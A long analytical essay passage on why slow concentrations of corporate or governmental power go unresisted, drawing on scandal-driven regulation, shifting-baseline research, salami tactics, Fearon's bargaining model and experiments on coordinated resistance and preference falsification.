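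Scandals also make issues easier to judge. Political scientists call an issue "hard" if voters have to work out where their interests lie, and "easy" if they react from the gut. Few people have a view on how an investment bank should manage conflicts of interest, but nearly everyone has one on a bank that knowingly sells its clients bad investments. Culpepper and Lee tested a similar idea in a 2016 online experiment, reported in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*. Compared with a control group, people who read an article that made Goldman Sachs's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, the face of banking felt more negative emotion, wanted more regulation and blamed banks more for the financial crisis. *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, says that the scandal articles in the larger bank experiments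 worked by making people angry.

It is less clear whether scandals reveal opinions or create them. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper tells Kempf that they do both, but that the views mostly exist beforehand and other concerns crowd them out. If so, discontent can build up for years while a company grows, and a fairly small scandal could release it, whereas those years would contribute nothing if the scandal created the views.

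### Scandals that helped a law through

Culpepper and Lee first noticed the pattern in the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2010 the bill was stalled in the Senate, where Republicans were using the filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority block a vote, to extract concessions. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours. His staff had found emails in which employees used obscenities about investments the bank was selling to its own clients. When Levin asked the chief financial officer how he felt about that, he replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email" (Prospect, *A right good scandal*, 2026).

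The filibuster ended within days, and the bill became law within three months. According to Culpepper and Lee, no one in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it had become too embarrassing. The Securities and Exchange Commission had added to the pressure by suing Goldman for fraud 11 days before the hearing. Republicans had also been bargaining over the bill's contents, so the scandal may have affected how strong the law was more than whether it passed.

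The second case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and technology companies lobbied hard against it. On 2 June 2013 Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the bill through the European Parliament, complained that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, most of them from outside the EU. Four days later, newspapers published the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They showed the agency collecting data from large technology companies. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible for the bill, promoted it as Europe's answer to the revelations. As Prospect recounts, only ten members of the Parliament voted against it in March 2014. It took effect in May 2018.

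The same leaks produced no general privacy law in the United States. Culpepper told Grossmann that officials in the Obama administration had no bill ready in 2013. By the time they wrote one, the anger had passed and the commerce secretary was trying to mend relations with the technology companies. Officials consulted those companies, which had never wanted a bill, and weakened it until privacy campaigners no longer wanted it either.

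The Cambridge Analytica scandal helped produce a privacy law in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer with no background in privacy, was already collecting signatures to put one to the state's voters when news broke in 2018 that the consulting firm had harvested Facebook users' data. State legislators now expected his measure to win, so they passed a law of their own that they could amend later. Companies soon tried to weaken it. Mactaggart went back to the voters with a stricter version, and about 56% of them approved it in 2020.

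In all these successes the response was under way before the scandal broke. Dodd–Frank began with the financial crisis, which was itself a disaster, but no single disaster or scandal produced the GDPR proposal or Mactaggart's campaign. The official behind the GDPR proposal and Mactaggart, a private citizen, each took up a slow-moving problem on their own initiative. This counts against the claim that nobody acts without a trigger, but it fits a weaker claim, that people may well start a response to slow change but companies can usually stall or weaken it until a scandal makes obstruction damaging to them.

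### Why Exxon and FTX changed little

In 2015 Inside Climate News revealed that Exxon's own scientists had modelled global warming accurately since the late 1970s. The company had nevertheless spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain. Exxon had misled far more people than Goldman, which had misled its clients, but the revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy.

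Culpepper and Lee think the Exxon scandal came too late in the United States. By 2015 climate change was already an easy issue for Americans, meaning that they had a gut reaction to it, and that reaction followed their party. In survey experiments, reading about Exxon made British, French and German people want more climate regulation. In the United States it had that effect on Democrats but not on Republicans. In Culpepper and Lee's 2023 survey of 36,000 people in the same four countries, Prospect reports, Americans had typical opinions about the climate but were unusually certain that they understood the issue. A scandal can turn a hard issue into an easy one, but it has much less effect if party loyalty has already done so.

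FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been passing customers' money to his own trading firm, which gambled with it. Republicans and Democrats agreed overwhelmingly that he was guilty, but they disagreed about the cause. In a survey that Prospect cites, 31% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The figure was 42% among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet and 12% among Republicans who first heard it from a right-leaning one. Left-leaning outlets had written about an unregulated market, and right-leaning ones about the moral failings of a man who gave heavily to Democrats. According to Culpepper, the views of people who followed the other side's media fell in between. The coverage probably shaped their views, although people who choose the other side's media may already have been more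 moderate.

Together, the cases suggest four conditions for a scandal to change the law. First, voters' views of the issue are not already fixed along party lines. Second, many voters already resent the industry. Third, the media give broadly the same account of what went wrong, and that account points to a remedy. Fourth, somebody has a bill ready in an institution that can pass it.

These conditions are plausible, but Culpepper and Lee derived them from the same few cases that the conditions are meant to explain. FTX shows the risk of doing this. More than 70% of the people they surveyed said they knew little about cryptocurrency, so the issue was about as hard as an issue can be. Culpepper told Grossmann that their logic should have applied, but it didn't, and the lack of a shared account looks like an explanation found afterwards. Four conditions can explain almost any outcome across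 about half a dozen cases, so only predictions made before the next scandal would test the theory properly.

Culpepper says that AI is a classic case of latent opinion, because majorities of voters on the left and the right want more regulation of it while political leaders hold back. He expects a financial crash or a serious safety failure to activate that opinion and bring major regulation. AI still looks like a hard issue, as cryptocurrency did in 2022, and his prediction could fail in the same way if each party's media blamed the event on something different.

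### Do the successes add up to much?

Public opinion can shift without producing a law. In 2019, 60% of Americans wanted tighter gun rules, yet for most of the preceding decades mass shootings had tended to lead to looser ones. The bank research project's report on CORDIS lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland as the countries with the most significant banking reforms after 2008, yet Switzerland is the only country where scandal articles had no significant effect in either experiment. The Swiss public may have been angrier in 2009 than in 2020. Swiss officials may also have reformed the banks because a failure would have been ruinous for a small country, whatever the public felt. The same project found that news coverage of regulation rose and fell with coverage of scandals from 2012 onwards, but journalists may mention regulation in stories about scandals without any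 law following.

Lee told Grossmann that if researchers pooled every scandal, the effect "might not be that big and it might not be that positive". He and Culpepper study the exceptions because they want to know what is possible, so these cases cannot show how likely the next scandal is to bring a law. Nohrstedt and colleagues did not select cases for success, and their result for natural disasters suggests that the average effect of scandals could be close to zero.

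Scandals may also be losing their force. Prospect points out that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old, and that the public has since become more divided about basic facts. California's privacy laws are newer, so the objection is not decisive. The media scholar Dave Karpf argues that a scandal needs a large news outlet to carry it to people of all parties, and that billionaires have been buying such outlets. His examples include the Ellison family's purchase of CBS, which broadcasts the investigative programme *60 Minutes*. Growing power can therefore raise the threshold for a response, because an owner who can keep a story small doesn't have to defeat the law it might have led to.

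Scandals are probably a weaker check on a government than on a company. Lee says that American political scandals have lost much of their effect since the 1990s because voters now judge them by party, as they did when President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky came out in 1998. Elected leaders who are gathering power belong to parties, while most people don't think of Google or Wells Fargo as belonging to one. The Snowden case is also weak evidence that scandals check governments. The leaks exposed government surveillance, but the GDPR does not cover national security. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but this was a much narrower change than the one Europe made for companies.

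Finally, the gains can erode. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd–Frank, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Culpepper says after California passed its privacy law, Amazon wrote a weaker one for Virginia and found a legislator to introduce it, to keep California's from becoming the national standard. About 20 states now have privacy laws, and California's is by far the strictest. Culpepper accepts that scandals rebalance power only for a time. He told Kempf that governments tend to over-regulate at such times and then roll back the rules that work badly. Kempf doubted that bad rules disappear so easily. Both could be right, since large companies will fight rules that limit them but have little reason to fight rules that mostly burden their smaller rivals.

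Because restraint erodes between scandals, occasional scandals can restrain a company only up to a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scandal every ten years adds 10 units of restraint, and that lobbying removes 5% of the existing restraint each year. About 40% is gone by the next scandal. Restraint is 10 after the first scandal, 16 after the second and nearly 20 after the third, but it never reaches 25, however many scandals follow. The company's power has no such limit, so if it keeps growing it will eventually exceed the restraint. Lee expects later scandals to have larger effects, because discontent builds up each time companies escape the consequences. That would raise the limit, provided people notice what happens between scandals.

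## Do people notice slow change?

People judge the present mostly against the recent past, so a steady trend can keep looking normal however far it goes. This is called a shifting baseline. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it in 1995, when he argued that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks of their early careers as the natural level and so missed most of the decline. Gains in power between scandals could go unnoticed in the same way. The popular illustration of the idea, a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils, is false. Frogs try to jump out once the water is uncomfortably hot, as Baird explains in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (2012).

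### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast a baseline shifts. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the mainland United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many were about the weather in each county and week. They took this count as a sign of how remarkable people found the temperature. Because some places and seasons had warmed more than others since the 1980s, the researchers could compare people who were having similar weather but had different recent experience of it.

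People commented more on unusual cold in cold seasons and on unusual heat in humid places. But where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, they no longer remarked on it. They stopped commenting on unusual heat even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The results fit a baseline of weather from two to eight years earlier, weighted toward the more recent of those years.

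Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped talking about the weather, but it bothered them as much as before. If people respond similarly to concentrated power, a lack of complaints about a company is poor evidence that they are content with it. Their discontent could remain as latent opinion until a scandal brings it out.

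Tweets measure what people think is worth mentioning, not what they know. Someone who no longer tweets about mild winters may still believe the climate is warming and vote accordingly. The researchers did find that belief in climate change varied between counties with how unusual recent temperatures were relative to the shifting baseline, but they call this an initial result. They studied only average temperatures, and think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

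A baseline like this would hide most of a long, steady rise. Suppose, for simplicity, that people give equal weight to each year from two to eight years ago. Their idea of normal is then five years out of date on average, so anything that rises steadily will always seem only five years' growth above normal. If a company's market share grows by two percentage points a year for 20 years, it gains 40 points but seems only 10 points above normal at the end. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions. Compared with 1981–2010, the United States becomes much hotter over this century, but compared with the shifting baseline, the average year seems only slightly warm and about a quarter of years seem cool.

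Faster change is much harder to miss. In Epoch AI's example, two companies raise their share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 84% in five years. If their share had been steady at 20% before that, people's baseline in the fifth year would be about 27%, and they would see 57 of the 64 points gained. They would miss only about a tenth of this rise, compared with three-quarters of the 20-year one. Nobody has measured how fast people adjust their baseline for power, and they may get used to new technology sooner than to new weather. But if AI companies gain power as fast as in this example and people fail to notice, the reason is probably more that the information is obscure than that people have got used to the change.

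### The lake that stopped freezing

How gradual a trend looks also depends on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed one group a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures over time and another group a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

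Across 799 participants, people who saw the lake chart rated the impact an average of 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who saw the temperature chart (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the charts made no difference. In standard deviations, the difference between the charts is more than twice the effect that articles about bank scandals had on support for regulation, although a judgement about impact is probably easier to change than a view about policy.

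*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart did not show temperatures. The results were similar with real records of lakes and temperatures.

Liu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with 398 people to find out why. They asked participants whether they saw a sudden shift in the data, and in which year the biggest shift came. People who saw the yes-or-no chart were more likely to see a shift, and they agreed more closely about when it happened. The researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. The chart's effect may also come partly from being easier to read, and people may feel the loss of a frozen lake more than a rise in temperature. The idea for the experiment came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where residents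 could no longer skate on Lake Carnegie. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey attributes the result to the difference between a slope and a threshold, beyond which something that used to happen no longer does.

This weakens the argument that slow change escapes attention, because whether a change seems sudden depends partly on what people measure. A company's market share changes gradually, like the temperature graph. But a hospital may be able to buy its software from other suppliers for years and then lose that option, which is an abrupt change like the one at the lake. Campaigners could also design thresholds of this kind deliberately.

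But the participants saw the town's whole history on one chart, so they could compare recent winters with early ones. People in a real town live through one winter at a time, and after eight years without the lake freezing, they may no longer expect it to. The experiments are better evidence that a good record can correct a shifting baseline than that people will notice a threshold as they cross it. The researchers have not yet tested whether such charts lead anyone to act.

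### Misconduct that grows by small steps

Power often grows through conduct that somebody is supposed to check, such as a merger or an official's use of emergency powers. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiment on whether watchdogs overlook misconduct that grows slowly, but one of its two authors no longer stands by it.

In its first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too far out. This imitated the position of an auditor whose client pays the fees. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten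 rounds, then a jump to $14. The other half saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The group that had seen a gradual rise reportedly approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the other group.

In the second study, participants made their own estimates after seeing the inflated ones, and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group valued the jar at $11.14 on average and the abrupt group at $10.23. If these figures were sound, they would suggest that the slow rise had changed how much people thought the jar was worth, as well as what they were willing to sign.

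Readers now have little reason to rely on either result. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. "I have lost faith in the paper's claims," he wrote. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations of misconduct, which she denies. GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports that no Harvard faculty member had lost tenure before.

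Another team studied how people's own behavior changes when temptation grows slowly. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that participants cheated at twice the rate of the others if their opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew. The paper, *The Slippery Slope* (2015), attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of feeling that they have done wrong. This finding may help explain how managers or officials come to take powers they would once have refused, but the study didn't test whether observers would object.

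It is still plausible that observers tolerate small steps more than large ones, but without the penny-jar experiment, this hypothesis needs other evidence. Experiments on how voters react to step-by-step transgressions are more relevant to politics anyway.

### When threats become rare

People can also become more sensitive over time. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran seven studies in which participants judged a long series of items one at a time. In one, 48 Harvard students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. After 200 faces, the threatening ones became rarer for one group. These students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless, while those who kept seeing the original mix did not. Similarly, when participants judged the ethics of proposals for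 scientific research, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rare.

The effect appeared with dots that ranged from purple to blue, even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent.

If judgements about power work the same way, a society that has removed its worst monopolies and most corrupt officials should become alarmed about milder cases. Its citizens might then object to an early step toward concentrated power that their grandparents would have ignored, contrary to the idea that standards only slip.

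But these experiments also contain evidence for normalisation. When Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% in a study with 22 students, participants stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue before. If people judge abuses of power the same way, then as power concentrates and abuses become more common, each would have to be worse than the last to stand out. This evidence is narrow, because the researchers tested an increase only with dots, not with faces or ethical judgements.

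In another of the studies, with 37 students, the blue dots became rare gradually for some participants and all at once for others. Judgements shifted by about the same amount in both groups. If that holds more widely, people's reactions to abuses would depend on how common the abuses have become, and people would get used to a sudden wave of them too. However, a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

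Later research suggests that the effect depends on the setting. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect in judgements about symptoms. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) note that it seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's, so social norms probably play a part. They say a leading explanation is that people judge each item by where it falls among the others they have seen. A neutral face looks more threatening when it is among the most threatening faces around. When a researcher added more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. One very dominant company could therefore make several others look modest, even if each of those is more powerful than any company was a generation ago.

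People searching for rare targets usually become more reluctant to report one, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites evidence that the direction of this shift can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. A competition regulator seldom learns whether a merger it approved was the one that mattered, and voters almost never do. Both are therefore closer to the participants who judged faces, for whom there was no right answer to learn.

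### Power has no thermometer

Changes in weather should be easier to notice than changes in power, because everyone feels a heatwave and thermometers provide a record that doesn't shift with people's expectations. Most people depend on someone else to measure a company's market share and tell them what it is. There is also no agreed unit for measuring power. For example, AI compute looks much more concentrated by who owns the chips than by which developers use them, and both are reasonable measures of how concentrated AI is.

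The people who choose between such figures often have a stake in the answer. A search company can make its share look small by defining its market to include every app in which people look something up, while its rivals will define the market as narrowly as they can. A government that is gathering power may run the statistical office, so it can also change what the office publishes. No one in the experiments tried to mislead participants about the trend itself, so the results may make noticing look easier than it is. The judging tasks also required participants to decide whether each new case was acceptable, which most voters don't have to do.

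In other ways the experiments make slow change look harder to notice than it is in a society. Participants who judged dots and faces could not look up earlier cases, confer with each other or ask an expert. A society has archives, newspapers and specialists. It also has unions, opposition parties and rivals of whoever is gaining power, who have reason to alarm the public by reminding people how things used to be.

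A few people can also notice slow change on behalf of everyone else, as those who started the GDPR and California's privacy law did. Shifting baselines hinder this early work less, because specialists can consult old records. They matter more when a proposal needs wide public support, since most voters, if they think about a company's power at all, will compare it with what they remember from a few years ago.

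## Why might people who notice a slow shift in power still not resist it?

People who notice a slow shift in power may reasonably decide that no single step is worth a fight. In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The strategist Thomas Schelling later applied the idea to the Cold War, in which a superpower could begin with an intrusion "too small to provoke a reaction" and expand it gradually.

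*Salami Tactics*, an article on international expansion, defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change one side makes without asking, leaving the other to accept it or bear the burden of reversing it. The article cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by coercive threat. It argues that salami tactics are most attractive when retaliation is burdensome, the step is easy to take and hard to reverse, the rival does not fear further steps, and the aggressor expects further gains.

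A company can meet these conditions without planning to dominate anyone. Suppose it moves a hospital's records onto its own software. Leaving would be expensive for the hospital, and the old system is gone. The contract pays for itself, and a deal with one hospital looks like ordinary business. The deal also makes the next hospital easier to sign.

### Giving way with open eyes

A rival may give way even if it knows exactly what will follow. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon modelled two states that repeatedly divide a territory that is also a source of military strength. In each period the stronger side takes what it wants, and the weaker side either accepts the new division or fights. The winner of a fight gets everything permanently. Both sides are fully informed and can work out all the later moves.

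The model has four main quantities:

- *x* is the stronger side's share of the territory, from 0 to 1.
- *p*(*x*) is its chance of winning a fight when it holds *x*.
- *c* is what a fight costs the weaker side.
- δ is the weight on the future. If δ = 0.9, a gain one period away is worth 90% of the same gain now.

Holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, so holding it for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). Suppose the weaker side values territory in proportion to its size. If the stronger side holds *x* and demands *y*, the weaker side accepts when

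(1 − *p*(*x*))/(1 − δ) − *c* ≤ (1 − *y*) + δ[(1 − *p*(*y*))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The left-hand side is the value of fighting now. The odds still depend on the old share, because the stronger side has not had time to turn its gain into strength. The right-hand side is the value of keeping 1 − *y* for one period and then being able to fight at worse odds. The stronger side does best by demanding just enough to make these two values equal.

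In the simplest case, *p*(*x*) = *x*, so a state with 60% of the territory wins 60% of the time. The weaker side then gives up *c*(1 − δ)² in each period, which is 0.01 when *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9.

Suppose the territory starts evenly divided. Fighting is then worth 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4.0 to the weaker side. If that side accepts a demand for 0.51, it gets 0.49 now and a position worth 0.49/0.1 − 1 = 3.9 in the next period, for a total of 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4.0, so it has nothing to gain by fighting. Accepting a demand for 0.6 would be worth only 0.4 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.1, so it would fight.

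Starting from an even split, the stronger side still reaches 0.6 after ten steps of 0.01, and after fifty it has everything. The last ten steps may not be necessary, because once the weaker side is down to a tenth of the territory, a fight is worth 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0, so it might as well give up the rest.

The weaker side foresees all this and has made no mistake. The discounted sum of its dwindling shares is 4.0 at the start, exactly the value of fighting. Its eventual elimination hardly affects that sum, because at δ = 0.9 a loss 40 periods away counts for about 1.5% of the same loss today. People who care more than this about the distant future, or about their grandchildren, would resist more. At δ = 0.99, each slice shrinks to 0.0001, and taking the other half of the territory would require thousands of steps.

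Foresight does make the weaker side tougher. If territory gave no military strength, the odds would stay at 50:50 and the weaker side would accept a demand for 0.6 at once, since keeping 0.4 forever is also worth 4.0. The demands would then stop. Because territory does give strength, the weaker side refuses the big demand, but it loses the same amount over ten periods and then keeps losing.

### Where the slicing stops

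If each gain adds less to the stronger side's strength, the transfers can stop before the weaker side loses everything. Suppose *p*(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.5*x* over the relevant range, so that an extra percentage point of territory raises the chance of winning by only half a point. From an even split, the first slice is about 0.018, larger than before, because giving up territory hurts the weaker side's future odds less. But each slice is about 9% smaller than the last, and the transfers stop at *x* = 0.7.

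At that point the weaker side holds 30% of the territory but would win a fight 40% of the time. Fighting is worth 0.4/0.1 − 1 = 3.0 to it, the same as keeping its 30% forever (0.3/0.1 = 3.0), so the weaker side would fight over any further demand. If the stronger side had started with 80%, it would have had to give some back to avoid a fight.

Fearon also considers the opposite case, in which an extra point of territory raises the chance of winning by more than a point. The table shows the stronger side's share in all three cases, calculated from his equations with *p*(*x*) = 1.5*x* − 0.25 for the last case and the same *c* and δ throughout. The calculations account for the weaker side giving up once fighting is worth nothing to it.

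| Periods | Half a point of strength per point of territory | One point | One and a half points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 20 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 30 | 69% | 80% | 100% |
| 50 | 70% | 100% | 100% |

After ten periods, the stronger side has gained the most in the one case where it will never take everything, and the least in the case where it will take everything soonest. The early speed of a shift in power is therefore a poor guide to how far it will go. Small steps avoid a fight in all three cases, but how far power finally shifts depends on how much each gain increases the next.

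In these examples, one side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands. Fearon shows that the broad pattern holds under nearly any bargaining procedure, provided that both sides can always fight and the concessions all run in one direction. The two sides settle into a rough balance if territory adds little to strength, but if it adds a lot, whichever side is well ahead eliminates or nearly eliminates the other. The case with fifty equal steps, where *p*(*x*) = *x*, is less robust because the result depends on who makes the demands. If both sides had to agree to any change, the weaker side could probably refuse.

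### When the weaker side does fight

*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2013), a survey of bargaining models of war, explains that fully informed rivals can avoid war through a series of transfers, some of them very small. This fails if the prize can't be divided into small pieces, or if even a small transfer would make one side much stronger. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. The side that gained it would like to promise not to exploit the advantage, but the other side wouldn't believe the promise.

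The status quo can also survive if the stronger side can only make large demands. If the smallest possible demand in the fifty-step case were 0.05, accepting it would be worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.6 to the weaker side, so it would refuse. The stronger side would also be worse off fighting, so it would leave the border alone. A rule that forces many small changes into a single decision could protect the weaker side in the same way.

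Hidden information is another cause of fights. Baliga and Sjöström explain that it can be rational to refuse a demand for a concession because the demand may be a bluff, but if it isn't, the result may be war. *Salami Tactics* adds uncertainty about the aggressor's plans to its model, along with responses short of war, such as economic sanctions. Responses that are easy to use make small steps harder to get away with. A regulator that can impose a modest fine within a month may deter more small steps than one that can only bring a ten-year lawsuit.

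### Are companies and governments like Fearon's states?

Fearon suggests several uses outside international relations. Firms that dominate a market may bargain over market shares by threatening a price war, which a firm with a larger share can better withstand. Parties or ethnic groups in an unstable democracy may fear that a rival will use any power they concede to take more. Parties may also bargain over an electoral system that will determine their later strength. In a footnote, he mentions a dictator who bargains with an opposition over state resources or civil liberties, with civil war as the alternative.

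Fearon does not list a company facing a regulator or the public among his examples, and the model fits that case less well. A court rarely gives the winner everything permanently, although Fearon reports similar results when a fight only changes each side's share and bargaining continues. In the model, one side's gain is also the other's loss, but customers may benefit from a company's growth.

Companies and governments probably differ most in *p*(*x*), the chance of winning a fight after gaining *x*. As long as judges are independent, doubling a company's market share does not double its chance of winning in court, and could lower it, since antitrust law treats dominant firms more strictly. That resembles the case in which the transfers stop. A government that gains control of the courts, the police or the election rules controls the institutions that would decide the next fight. That is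 closer to the case in which small gains lead to total control. Nobody has measured *p*(*x*) for either, so these comparisons are a matter of judgement.

Society's dependence on the company can remove the limit on how much the company can take. In the case where the transfers stop, they stop at *x* = 0.5 + 0.2*c*, where *c* is the harm a fight would do to society. If the company becomes so useful that *c* rises from 1 to 2, the stopping point moves from 0.7 to 0.9. At *c* = 2.5, the transfers continue until the company has everything, even though its odds in a fight are no better than before.

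Short political horizons also help the stronger side. A minister who thinks mainly about the next election has a lower δ, and lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 makes each slice in the fifty-step case four times as large. But Baliga and Sjöström mention research showing that a side that has already gained a lot may become less willing to fight, because it has more to lose. A rich company may settle with a regulator for that reason.

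Fearon's model has only two sides, and he notes that coalitions could complicate the result if there were more. It also treats each side as a single decision-maker, as Baliga and Sjöström point out about the models in their survey. This is a serious limitation when applying the model to a society, where millions of people could all agree that they should fight now and still fail to do so because each is waiting for the others.

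### Resistance that needs company

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power only if doing so is in their interest, which it is if enough citizens would resist a violation together. But citizens' situations differ, and some may gain from a violation that harms others.

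Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned Weingast's game into an experiment. A leader can take from one or both of two subjects. Each victim loses 6 units, of which the leader gets 3 and the other 3 are destroyed. Resisting is costly whether or not it works, and it works only if both subjects do it. If the leader takes from both, each has good reason to resist as long as the other will. If the leader takes from one and gives the other a unit of the proceeds, the subject who benefits has a selfish reason not to resist, and so does the victim, who expects no help.

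In Weingast's solution, the game repeats indefinitely, so each subject can threaten never to help the other again unless the other helps now. If the subjects are patient, this threat can deter the leader altogether. Cason and Mui point out that the leader can also use repetition, by making anyone who helped the victim the next target.

Cason and Mui tested this on 378 people at two universities, in 42 sessions of the repeated game, with neutral wording and real money. When leaders tried to take from both subjects in the first ten periods, the subjects successfully resisted together 69% of the time. Leaders learned quickly, and after that 95.5% of the violations targeted only one subject. Even where the subjects could not communicate, leaders used this divide-and-conquer strategy at least half the time. The predicted retaliation also occurred. In nine games from one set of eight-period games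 in which violations mostly continued, only the beneficiary resisted the leader's first attempt. In eight of those nine, the leader made that person the new victim.

Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the leader could not see which subject had resisted. Violations also fell substantially when subjects could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports a later experiment in which successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when subjects could write freely instead of sending only restricted messages. Cason and Mui also found the same rates of resistance and violation when each player was a small group making a joint decision.

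An experiment in which two subjects can message each other is very different from a nation, where a company or government can often see who is organising against it. But the experiments do support the idea that taking from one group at a time is safer than taking from everyone at once. A company can take more from its suppliers this year and from its business customers the next, and use some of the proceeds to lower prices for consumers.

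Small steps also make it hard to resist together, because people have to agree on which step is one too many. A focal point is a clear line or event that lets many people expect each other to act at the same moment. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that law can serve this purpose. In their account, ordinary citizens can punish wrongdoing together, for example by refusing to cooperate with the culprit, only if they share a clear standard of what deserves punishment.

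Suppose 1,000 people would each object once a company's market share reached some personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. As the share rises from 50% one point at a time, each step angers 20 more people. If resistance needs 300 people at once and each person gives up after five steps, no more than 100 are ever ready to act. If they stay angry for good, 300 are ready when the share reaches 65%. If all 1,000 had agreed on a limit of 60%, they would all act together at that point. The company might stop at 59%, but then the agreed limit would have kept its share from growing further.

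A scandal can also bring people together by making a private suspicion common knowledge, but a slow shift in power has no particular day when this happens.

### Discontent that nobody shows

People may also hide their discontent, so each underestimates how many others share it. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls hiding one's views in this way preference falsification. In his model, people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public. The larger the opposition seems, the easier it is to join, and those who dislike the government most join first.

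Suppose ten suppliers resent a dominant company, but each will complain publicly only if enough others already have. The two boldest each need one other supplier to go first, the next needs two, the one after that needs three, and so on up to nine, so none of them complains. If the company then cancels one of the boldest suppliers' contracts and that supplier speaks out, the second joins, then the third, and soon all ten are complaining, even though the other nine resent the company no more than before.

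Greater discontent does not necessarily lead to open opposition. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately wants the most radical change on offer, but nobody openly opposes the government. If people came to expect more than 15% of the population to join the opposition, the opposition would grow until it included everyone. Kuran cites research that found no correlation between levels of discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960.

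Kuran developed the theory to explain why major revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his country as an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. *Now out of Never* applies the same explanation to Eastern Europe in 1989. By hiding their hostility, people there had given governments they despised an "aura of invincibility". In Fearon's terms, they overestimated *p*(*x*), which leads people to concede larger slices than they need to.

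The theory is hard to test because people usually reveal hidden opinions only after a government has fallen, when everyone has a reason to claim they always opposed it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* found in a computer simulation that a refined version of the theory could reproduce a pattern of rare but sweeping collapses. This result makes the mechanism more plausible but does not prove that it caused any particular revolution.

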